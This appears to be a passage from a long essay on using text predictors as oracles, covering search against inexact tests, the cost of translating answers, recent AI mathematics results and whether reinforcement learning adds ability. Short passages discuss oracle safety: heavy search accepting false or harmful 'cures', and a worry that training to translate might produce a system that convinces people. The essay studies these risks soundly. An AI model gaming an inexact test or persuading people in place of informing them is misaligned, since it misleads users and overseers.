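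Byrnes replied that future predictors would use search everywhere. A system given "The proof of this theorem is" and some time to think would search its mathematical concepts before completing the sentence. Byrnes compared this to code that looks for a substring in a string. A world model is a complicated data structure, and looking for a path through it is an algorithm like any other. The search would be worrying if it took over more computing power or printed something manipulative, but Byrnes saw no reason why a known, fixed algorithm would do either.

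Byrnes also argued that predictors can go beyond human knowledge. A system that has learned to fill in reported results, such as how a treated cell looked under the microscope, could also predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can only repeat what people have said, but it doesn't cover the search for an Alzheimer's cure. Finding a treatment that produces a desired result can be harder than predicting what a given treatment will do, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. A predictor that is excellent at predicting results could still need an impossible number of attempts to find a cure.

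The safety of a search depends largely on how it tests its candidates. In the factoring example the test is exact, so an accepted pair of primes is right however many pairs the search has tried. Substring search is similar. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern relays Nick Bostrom's observation that people can check an oracle's answers to some hard problems with little effort. Byrnes's comparison works best for these problems.

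There is no such test for a cure, because nobody can run a billion clinical trials, so the search must rely on the predictor's own estimate of whether a treatment would work. Suppose one in a billion candidate treatments is a real cure, and the predictor correctly accepts it but also wrongly accepts one useless candidate in a million. A search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand false cures and one real one. The predictor is wrong about only 0.0001% of candidates, yet an accepted candidate has about a 0.1% chance of being a cure. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate may not help, because a high score can come from a large error as easily as from a good treatment. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, makes the same point about functions that score how good an action looks. Such a function can be right almost always on natural inputs and still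 be unsafe to use for guiding an enormous search.

Even a perfect estimate of effectiveness leaves out conditions that nobody wrote down, so a treatment that removes every symptom by sedating the patient for life might pass. Byrnes words the question to exclude such results by asking what a human would plausibly find. This should help, but it also restricts the search to treatments the predictor rates as likely human proposals, which may not include the cure. Searching further from human proposals loses some of the protection.

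The commenter was therefore right that search can undo a text predictor's common sense, though search is not in itself a form of agency, as Byrnes argued. The danger comes from optimising heavily against an inexact test. Under Byrnes's constraints, the oracle cannot request more data or run simulations while answering, which makes this problem harder to fix. Byrnes later added a note to the post saying that the approach no longer seemed exciting.

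### Four thousand open problems

Mathematics now provides the best evidence on whether a language model can find answers that no text contains, because its results can be tested exactly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (TheZvi, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Another result lowers the best known exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. This exponent determines how the work grows with the size of the matrices. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result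 took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

These answers could not simply be looked up, though some of the ideas behind them may have been available. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post critical of the October release, asks whether the model had access to mathematicians' private work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denied a similar suggestion about its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Private drafts could account for a few results at most, unless mathematicians in many fields had hundreds of unpublished solutions. Published ideas probably account for more, but finding the right idea among millions of papers and making it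 work on an open problem is already a demanding way to locate an answer.

A smaller test controlled for this better. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* notes that none had ever appeared on the internet. OpenAI judged at least five of its model's attempts likely to be correct (*first proof submissions*, 2026). It had also thought a sixth was correct, until expert commentary persuaded it otherwise.

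Blind search cannot explain any of this. If a proof is 10,000 characters long and each character is one of fifty, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ candidates, and three hours of computation could check only a negligible fraction of them. The model must propose promising steps far more often than chance and detect failures early. Suppose a proof needs thirty steps, and the model gets each step right one time in four. Writing out complete proofs and checking them only at the end would take about 10¹⁸ attempts on average. If the model can recognise a wrong step as soon as it has written it, the average is 120 attempted steps. On Zvi's reading of the published reasoning, a large part of the model's effort went into verification, which is consistent with this explanation.

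The final check also matters. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so those proofs are correct no matter how strange the search was. The three manuscripts that the company withdrew had no Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI warned of possible problems in results it had not formalised. This is a practical example of the contrast in the Alzheimer's exchange between an exact test, which removes false solutions, and a model's own judgement, which lets some through.

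The model reported no solution or progress on about nine in ten problems, although OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of them. Across problems, the instructions were equally clear and the output was the same kind of mathematical prose. If translation had been the main obstacle, success would have depended on how hard a problem was to state or its solution to write up. It is much more likely that the model could not find proofs for the unsolved problems with the computation it had.

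### What further training added

The October model was not a pure predictor. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the model's training, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says only that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. OpenAI has said a little more about an earlier result, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had not tailored to search through proof strategies. Reasoning models are language models trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

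One way reinforcement learning can help is by changing what the model is trained to produce. In 2019 the commenter pointed out that even a predictor that "understood" a cure would not necessarily state it, because the most likely continuation of a prompt about an unsolved problem is what people usually write about unsolved problems. For a famous conjecture, that is a survey of failed attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward the model for producing a solution instead.

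Further training also makes the search more efficient. If a model has probability p of producing a correct proof in one attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose training raises p from one in a million to one in ten. The base model, given an exact checker, could then find the same proof with 100,000 times as many attempts on average. In that case, training has replaced computation done when the question is asked with computation done beforehand. Training might also have taught methods that the base model would practically never have tried, which the section after next considers. The October results can't distinguish these cases, because OpenAI did not publish a run of the underlying base model on the same problems with a checker.

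They establish that a system that began as a predictor can answer very hard questions with little interface around it. A short prompt was enough to start the search. They leave open how much of the search ability came from prediction.

### How much of the work is locating

Some hard questions have short answers, such as two primes, a sequence of twists of a cube, or the name of an effective drug. These answers need almost no translation, but finding them can take more ability than any person has. In the original argument, translation is the step that requires general intelligence, but for these questions the capability is needed mainly to find the answer.

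Questions that call for an explanation require both inference and translation. With the question about the dry summer, finding which quantities made a difference is inference, and the result is the same whoever asks. An oracle might compute, for example, what would have happened if the sea had been cooler or the winds had shifted. Deciding which causes a particular farmer needs to hear about, and in what words, is translation. The 2012 worry about turning raw calculations into readable descriptions conflated the two tasks, since some of the intelligence thought necessary for description is needed for inference.

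An oracle still needs general intelligence if the capability it requires is locating information rather than translating it. Answering arbitrary questions takes different methods, and some component has to choose among them. One participant in the 2012 debate imagined a collection of narrow tools, with one more tool to decide which of them to use on each question. The participant thought that a system that could write the missing tools itself would need general intelligence, because it would have to understand the questions. But the predictor itself can choose or write the methods if it has learned enough from its data about how people solve problems. The builder might then add only a loop that requests candidates and a test that rejects bad ones.

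The search loop is easy to write. Its test is also easy to write for factoring, but harder for a theorem, because someone must check that the Lean statement matches the theorem people had in mind. For a cure, the test would have to capture what patients and doctors mean by "cure." Some of the translation from what people mean into a test therefore has to happen before the search begins.

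## What translation consists of and how much capability it needs

Translation happens both before and after the search for an answer. It includes matching the model's internal variables to human concepts, interpreting what the asker means, and explaining the result so that this particular listener understands it. These three tasks need very different amounts of capability.

### Matching, interpreting and explaining

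The Othello probes are a simple case of matching. Finding the right labels took researchers some thought, but applying a probe takes only arithmetic. A translator for many subjects would need many probes, and the one for "unemployed" would be larger than the one for an Othello disc. But each match is narrow, and a large collection of them is closer to a dictionary than to a general intelligence.

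Interpreting is harder to divide up in this way. A customer who holds up a packet of pills and asks a pharmacist "Are these safe?" may be pregnant, about to drive, or buying them for a dog. People leave out most of the conditions that matter to them, and those conditions can come from any part of life, so a programmer can't list them in advance. Interpreting therefore plausibly needs broad competence.

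The capability needed to explain an answer depends on the question. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost nothing to choose. But if the customer asks why two drugs interact, only a few of the thousands of true statements about liver enzymes would help. Choosing them requires an estimate of what this customer already believes, and a good comparison might come from an unrelated subject, such as plumbing or traffic. Open-ended explanation is therefore another task that plausibly requires broad competence.

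The tasks also overlap. Whether a chemical state of the body counts as "cured" depends on what patients want, so matching that concept takes some of the same knowledge of people that interpreting does.

### Why translation might need general intelligence

The commenter in the exchange about Alzheimer's disease said that an otherwise perfect world model that had learned nothing special about humans would answer a request for a cure with a list of quantum field configurations. Doctors couldn't use the list even if every detail were correct.

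A world with ten variables, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A yes-or-no property of this world is a choice of which states count as "yes", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. Picking out one of them with no other guidance takes 1,024 bits. Human languages have words for very few of the possible properties of the real world, and physics alone doesn't indicate which ones. People have the concepts "cure", "weekend" and "rent" because of their own needs and customs. A perfect physical model would contain people, but only as arrangements of the same fields as everything else, so their concepts would still have to be located within it.

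Questions can also be about anything, so a translator that handles all of them would need the concepts people use in medicine, law, cooking and every other subject. It would also need to understand the people asking well enough to fill in what they left out. A system that could do this, even for subjects nobody anticipated, would be close to a general intelligence.

Thane Ruthenis makes a version of this argument in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on reading the world models of AI systems. A network trained to answer questions or complete videos must simulate the world, find the data that the task calls for, and put them into a format people understand. Ruthenis expects the last two steps to need general intelligence as simulations become more complex, and worries about what goals would come with it. The goal of translating an output for people might be close to the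 goal of convincing people of it, and training could produce the second by mistake.

These arguments make a good case that answering arbitrary questions takes broad knowledge of people, but they don't show that the translator has to supply that knowledge.

### Borrowing the map from text

The main reason to think translation doesn't require general intelligence is the same commenter's point that a good predictor of human text already has common sense. The predictor has learned how language maps to the world, so a translator can use that mapping and doesn't need its own.

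All three tasks occur in the training data. Text about illness connects words to symptoms, tests and treatments, which helps with matching. On a medical forum, someone asks whether a pill is safe, and another person replies by asking whether they plan to drive. A model that predicts the reply well has learned something about interpreting. The same facts about the heart appear in books for children and books for surgeons, and predicting both means adjusting the explanation to the reader. The builder then only has to add something that gets the model to use these abilities, which may be as little as a prompt, as the next section discusses.

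Borrowing has limits because the map covers only concepts that people write about, and it may be less complete where they write little. It also connects words only to the parts of the world model that the predictor uses for words. Laubrock's probes found information about the origin of German texts that the models' own answers did not use, so the map can miss some of what a predictor represents.

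Under this reply, translation does take broad knowledge, but that knowledge is in the predictor. If the predictor was not trained on text, a builder could still take the map from a separate text predictor, but would then have to connect the two predictors.

### Measuring what the translator adds

To compare these cases we need a measure of what a builder must add to a given predictor. The extraction cost has three components: program length, training data and computation. The first has an exact definition, which comes from the theory of conditional description length. Let P be a predictor and Q a set of questions, with a standard for what counts as an acceptable answer for the person asking. Define

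C(Q | P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that, given P, answers every question in Q acceptably within a fixed time.

"Given P" means that the program can run the predictor and read its weights, and that neither adds to the program's length. Let C(Q) be the length of the shortest program that does the same job with no predictor, and ℓ(P) the length of the predictor itself. Apart from a small overhead,

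C(Q) ≤ ℓ(P) + C(Q | P),

because joining the predictor to its translator gives a program that answers the questions without further help. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the translator:

C(Q | P) ≥ C(Q) − ℓ(P).

C(Q | P) also can't exceed C(Q) by more than the overhead, since a translator can do everything itself without using the predictor.

Suppose that answering open-ended questions from scratch takes a program of at least a billion bits. The lower limit on the translator's size is then a billion bits minus the length of the predictor. A text predictor with 60 billion weights of 16 bits each is about a trillion bits long, so the limit is negative and doesn't rule out a translator as small as a ten-word prompt of 60 characters, or 480 bits. A weather simulation of 100 million bits would need a translator of at least 900 million bits, nearly two million times as long as that prompt. Both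 combined systems would answer the same questions and be equally general. We therefore can't infer the translator's size from the generality of the whole system unless we also know what the predictor contributes.

Program length is an imperfect measure of intelligence. A table of museum opening times is long but has no intelligence, while a short program with enough time and data could train a general intelligence from scratch. The definition therefore includes a time limit, and training data and computation must be counted separately. There is also no general way to compute C(Q | P). A working translator shows that C(Q | P) is at most the translator's length, so one small translator that worked on open-ended questions would refute the translator claim for its predictor. Failed attempts, however many, would not prove the claim, because they don't rule out a small translator that works.

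### Will the picnic be rained off?

A single question shows how differently the cost can fall. Suppose someone asks "Will our picnic be rained off tomorrow?"

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the temperature, pressure, wind and rainfall in each one. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting points, because small measurement errors grow. A program of a few dozen lines can count the runs in which the cell containing the park gets more than half a millimetre of rain an hour between noon and three. If 12 out of 50 runs do, the program prints "Probably not, but there's about a one in four chance."

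The program is short because people have already done the translating. The simulation's designers did the matching when they labelled the rainfall variable. The programmer decided which hours matter and how much rain ends a picnic, and chose words for 24%. If the asker adds, "My father uses a wheelchair. Will the field be all right?", the answer also depends on yesterday's rain, the drainage of the soil and how wheels behave in mud, and the program covers none of these. A programmer could add them, but the next question might be about something else, such as wasps. As Q grows from one question to any question about a day out, the capability needed approaches that of a system with a broad knowledge of ordinary life.

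A text predictor has the opposite strengths. It can connect a wheelchair to soft ground without help, because people have written about both. But its training text ended before anyone measured the air that will bring tomorrow's weather. If it answers from its training alone, it can only draw on things like how often rain falls there in June. No translator can extract whether it will rain tomorrow from a model that lacks the information to determine it, so a translator that seemed to do so would have to contain its own forecast.

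A short program can connect the simulation to the text predictor. It prints the simulation's figures as labelled text, such as "rainfall at 13:00, 0.2 mm", and places them before the question for the predictor to continue. The complete system has broad competence even though this program lacks it.

The connecting program is short only because the simulation's variables have names. A network that learned to forecast from raw radar images would have no variable labelled "rainfall", so the task of matching the word to the network's internal values would remain.

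### Whether different learners share concepts

The matching would be much easier if different learners tended to settle on the same concepts. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient abstractions depend largely on the world rather than on the mind describing it. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only the information that matters far away or that appears in many parts of the system. If the hypothesis is right, AI systems trained on the same world as people would arrive at concepts that people already have or, in a new field, would have reached themselves.

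Ruthenis illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. While it crosses empty space, its future positions lie along a line, so one can predict them without tracking individual cells. The cells matter again only when the glider approaches something else. Representing gliders is therefore useful for both people and any predictor with limited memory.

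If the hypothesis holds, matching requires much less information. An arbitrary property of ten on-or-off variables takes 1,024 bits to specify. If a predictor instead organises its world into a million natural concepts, specifying one of them takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The translator would still need a way to identify the right concept, but a few labelled examples might be enough.

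The experiments on small predictors give the hypothesis mixed support. The Othello networks represented the discs, but the number of past positions an orbit model could use affected whether it represented the force or the ellipse more accurately. What a learner represents therefore depends on its design as well as on the world.

One reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that even a fairly strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI spends enough capacity to learn properly, and that people can understand. The reader thought trees and dogs would probably meet all three conditions. Another reader was very optimistic about finding chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values.

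Even natural concepts can group the same things in incompatible ways. In Ruthenis's example, summarising the world's population by country gives concepts with a lot of information about appearance, while summarising it by occupation gives concepts such as "mathematician" and "artist". Both groupings are real and useful, but combining the national summaries can't recover "mathematician". A predictor trained for one purpose may have only the grouping that the asker doesn't need. Ruthenis agrees that an AI would learn only the layers of abstraction it has a use for.

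The hypothesis therefore helps most with physical things that behave in much the same way no matter who observes them. It helps less with concepts such as "rained off" or "cured", whose boundaries depend on what people care about. A map learned from text is more useful for those.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

A predictor may also have concepts for which people have no counterpart. It might forecast reactions to a drug with a variable that combines ten thousand measurements, none of which matters much on its own. Whether a translator can convey such a concept depends on how long its definition is in terms people already have. A single clause defines "mine" and "yours" for Othello discs, and teachers often introduce new concepts this way. But if the shortest definition is a list of ten thousand numbers, even an extremely capable translator cannot give a person the concept.

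This limits explanations more than answers. When a patient asks whether a drug will make them ill, the question is in human terms, and the answer is yes or no even if the calculation uses variables that nobody can grasp. The translator has to put only the result into human terms. It can't give the reason, beyond reporting that patients with similar readings usually react badly. People also can't ask about a danger for which they have no concept, so an oracle might answer every question correctly without ever mentioning the danger.

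Ruthenis suggests a way to avoid matching concepts one at a time. Researchers who had learned to read an alien world model would probably have a mathematical definition of translating between two sets of concepts. They could program that definition into an AI so that it translated people's instructions into its own concepts as they were meant. The same method would work for subjects nobody had prepared for. Ruthenis expects one method to be enough because many parts of an advanced AI would have to use the same world model. If a planning component must be able to look up any fact, the facts need a consistent format, and anyone who works out the format can read all of them.

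Ruthenis admits that language models didn't seem to have a unified world model that stores knowledge in a common format. Researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were there, but when the prompt was about Rome, the tower didn't appear. If the model had stored all its facts about Rome together, the edit should have worked in both directions. Ruthenis suspects that this is partly because researchers have missed the unified world model and partly because it emerges only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but neither is evidence that a common format exists.

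Ruthenis expected translation to need general intelligence in a network that has to learn it for itself during training. The proposal is consistent with this, because researchers who had the mathematics could write the method down instead. Running the method might take very little intelligence, even if inventing it took a great deal. The resources needed for extraction would then be measured by the length of the written method and the computation it uses.

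Even so, a general method for converting concepts would mostly help with matching. In the picnic example, the variables already had labels, but the programmer still had to decide which hours mattered, how much rain was too much and what to tell the asker.

### A checked proof that people could not read

People can know that an answer is right long before they finish explaining it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. By the next day, Rubinstein's computers had compiled every file and confirmed every step,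 and a second, independently written checking program had found no errors.

Little translation remained for the question "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" Somebody had to check that the theorem in the code meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and then the answer was one word. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists this check among four questions for judging such proofs that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. "Why is it true?" was harder to answer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

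The code gave readers little help. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of its files contained comments. The final argument took up just 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the mathematical tools for it. A team in Zagreb set out to turn the proof into ordinary mathematical prose, and its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, described the work in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. At least ten readable accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of the release, but they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. The main technical idea, constructing an object called a theta tower, lay under many layers of definitions. Several dozen AI agents took four days to reach it, and mathematicians gave them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost.

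Part of this work was matching steps in the code to known mathematics. The team recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the crucial steps, though the code did not mention them. This was easier in Lean than it would be with a neural network, because the code builds on definitions that people have written and named, while a predictor's activations do not.

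Slijepčević called the work more a feat of engineering than of mathematics, which suggests that the translation was easier than the discovery, at least up to the point the team reached. But the translators were general-purpose AI agents and professional mathematicians, so the case doesn't show that a narrower system could have done it. It better fits the idea of borrowing existing intelligence, since Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with Claude and two other companies' models, Codex and Gemini, and didn't have to build a new intelligence.

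On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines. According to ITHome, they unrolled the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for parts to simplify, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, which they found through more search, using Lean as an exact test. The result was more than 200 times shorter, but Sernau's team noted that no mathematician had read it through and that no paper accompanied it. A second edition, of about 300,000 lines, put readability first and came with documentation for human readers, so the shortest form of an answer is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

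Written accounts were still incomplete at the start of December. Rubinstein's 265-page guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two fuller accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which their authors produced largely with AI and which no independent person had fully reviewed. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved. Slijepčević estimates that a professional mathematician could now check the whole proof by reading it, but would probably need several years.

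Slijepčević believes that there is a short, elegant proof that a mathematician could understand intuitively. Finding it would take another search, this time with the condition that readers understand why the hypothesis is true, which Lean can't test.

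## Getting answers as predicted text

The agents that turned the Riemann proof into prose were language models, which already produce readable text. A builder whose predictor is a language model may not need a separate translator. Someone writes the start of a document that would go on to contain the answer, and the model continues it.

### Writing the start of a document

Suppose a cook wants to know why kitchen knives go blunt. Given only the question, a base model might continue it as a forum thread, a quiz or a page from a shop's website. A better prompt is "Ask the Ironmonger. A reader wants to know why kitchen knives go blunt. Our ironmonger replies:". A program of a few lines draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After about a hundred rounds, the cook has a paragraph about thin steel edges bending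 on hard chopping boards. The cook wrote three short sentences and the program only ran this loop, so the model did the rest of the locating and translating.

The prompt works as evidence about what kind of document this is. Let z stand for whatever the context leaves open, such as the document's author, date and purpose. An ideal predictor then computes

P(continuation | context) = Σ P(z | context) × P(continuation | z, context), summed over all z.

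Mentioning an ironmonger makes the model give more weight to documents by people who know about steel and less to shopping pages. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this conditioning in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare the process that collects a model's training data to a camera pointed at the world, and explain that people can condition the model only on what the camera might record, not directly on facts. The cook therefore can't condition the model on the ironmonger being right, and can only add the sort of text that tends to appear around right answers.

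### How little a base model needs

The fourteen example conversations that researchers used in 2021 made a base model into a rudimentary assistant. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning it would take to make a good one. They made LIMA by training a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers. These examples contained about 750,000 tokens, roughly one for every two million tokens of pretraining. When people compared LIMA's answers with those of GPT-4, then the leading assistant, they preferred LIMA's or saw no difference in 43% of cases.

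In 2024, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues presented URIAL, a method that does not change the weights at all. It puts a fixed prompt of about a thousand tokens before each question, containing instructions and three example answers. This brought strong base models close to their fine-tuned versions on the team's tests. The team also compared base and fine-tuned models token by token and found that fine-tuning mostly changed stylistic elements, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers. As plain text, a prompt of that length is roughly 35,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the predictor's length.

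These base models had read many question-and-answer pages on the web, and perhaps the output of earlier chatbots, which could have taught them to answer questions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case. The team trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and then applied LIMA's recipe. To keep modern language out of the 1,000 answers, they allowed only words that appeared in the old passage behind each answer, plus a short list of function words. Claude wrote the matching questions, which people then reviewed. The model performed about as well as other historical models whose makers had used modern assistants to supervise the training. A predictor can therefore learn to answer questions without having read a chatbot's replies, although this one had read court testimony and parliamentary debates,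 in which people constantly answer questions.

These results are strong evidence against the translator claim for text predictors. A thousand tokens of instructions and examples can't contain a general intelligence, so the broad competence in the answers must come from the predictor. But the tests mostly measured whether people liked the answers to ordinary requests. An assistant can answer in the right form and still fail at hard mathematics, where later stages of training make the largest difference.

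### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a solution and a program checks it, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the training also penalises drift away from the base model, its ideal end point is

π(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p(x) is the base model's probability of writing response x, r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, nearly all the probability goes to correct responses, in the same proportions as before. The result is close to the base model conditioned on being right, and Hubinger and colleagues count this sort of training as another way of conditioning.

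On this account, training only brings out what the base model could already write. This simplifies actual training, in which every update changes weights that the model uses on all problems, so practice on easy problems might make the model far more likely to solve a hard one it has never solved. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. They compared the models on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once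 in 256 attempts.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they had lost some of their rarer successes.

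Lucky guesses could explain part of this. One of the benchmarks came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked by hand the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on an easier benchmark, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever passes the tests. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

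If the model already has the ability, a better way of sampling might bring it out without any training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete response to a power, such as the fourth, and sample from the result. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains how this differs from favouring likely words one at a time. Suppose a solution begins with "Factor" with probability 0.4 and has only one possible continuation, or begins with "Try" and has six, each giving a complete response with probability 0.1. Raising only the first word's probabilities to the fourth power reduces the chance of "Factor" to about 17%. Applying the same power to complete responses raises it to about 98%, because the probability of "Try" is divided among six less likely responses. Karan and Du report single-attempt results about as good as those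 from reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method needs much more computation per answer, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, using a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling brought no consistent gain. On an easier benchmark, power sampling gained 2 to 4 points but was still 8 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning.

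The same team then let the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the success rate to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain. Substituting the base model's most likely token at such positions raised the rate to only 14.7%, so the trained model's tokens mattered. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that much of what the model loses in training doesn't have to be lost to get the improvement.

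The 4% measures how much of the text has to change, not how small a program could make the changes. The mixture needs the whole trained model to pick the replacements, but one of them can be written in 56 bits, by the measure of program length used earlier. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces such openings to the training data, so the word probably acts as the ironmonger did, by making careful worked solutions a more likely kind of document.

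Other experiments have found gains that look like new ability. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed however many attempts it was given. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment didn't test a pure predictor. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the trainers follow a curriculum, controlling which problems the model gets as it improves.

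The two groups disagree less than they seem to. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has about a 0.03% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, so 256 attempts are too few to distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one. The difference also matters little to someone who wants an answer and can't pay for a million attempts. There is good evidence that a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes small models more reliable at things they could already do. The evidence is much weaker for the leading laboratories' models, whose training is longer and more varied, and whose base models outsiders usually can't test.

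### When the likely answer isn't the best one

A text predictor estimates what its sources would write. Its sources make mistakes, and a good predictor reproduces them.

Suppose visitors to a fair are guessing the weight of a 900 kg bull. Its thick coat misleads them, so their guesses average 950 kg, with a standard deviation of 80 kg. A predictor was trained on thousands of such guesses from many fairs, along with each animal's breed and measurements. Somebody gives it this bull's breed and measurements, followed by "I think he weighs", and samples a number. The result is about as good as one visitor's guess. Averaging a few hundred samples removes the scatter but not the visitors' shared error, so the average is still 950 kg.

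The predictor may nevertheless represent the true weight fairly accurately. Visitors guess higher for heavier bulls, so a good way to predict their guesses is to work out the weight from the breed and measurements, then add 50 kg for the coat. Training penalizes leaving out the last step. If the predictor centred its predictions on 900 kg with the same spread, its log loss would rise by 50²/(2 × 80²) ≈ 0.2 in natural units, or 0.28 bits per guess. As it gets better at predicting the visitors, it therefore repeats their error more closely, even if its internal estimate of the weight is more accurate than theirs.

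The remedy here is to ask for a different document. If the context is the top of a weighbridge ticket, with the animal's details and then "Weight in kg:", the most likely continuation is close to 900, because the tickets in the training data record readings from scales. The predictor can do this even for a bull that nobody has weighed, so it can give a correct answer that no source contains. But this works only because the training data include documents that reliably report weights, and few difficult questions have documents that reliable. A builder could instead train the model on feedback about honesty or use a design like Bengio's Scientist AI, but both change the predictor rather than just the prompt.

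### Asking for a better document

Hubinger and colleagues examine how much a very capable predictor could do if given better contexts. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there was, unfortunately, no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, the model wrote in an introduction that the report would give a full solution. The new text was more confident, but nothing in it was evidence of a better attempt. GPT-3.5 had also been trained further after learning to predict text, so the example only suggests how base models might behave.

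A spectacular title may suggest a joke or a story, so the paper proposes adding more context that only a serious document would have, such as reviews by other experts, later news reports, or a web address and date in a format that the training data always used truthfully. A similar suggestion, from the 2019 exchange about Alzheimer's disease, is for trainers to put a special token in the fifty clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, and for users to put the same token in their prompts. This should produce writing like the best human articles, but whether it would produce anything better depends on how the model generalises from the token.

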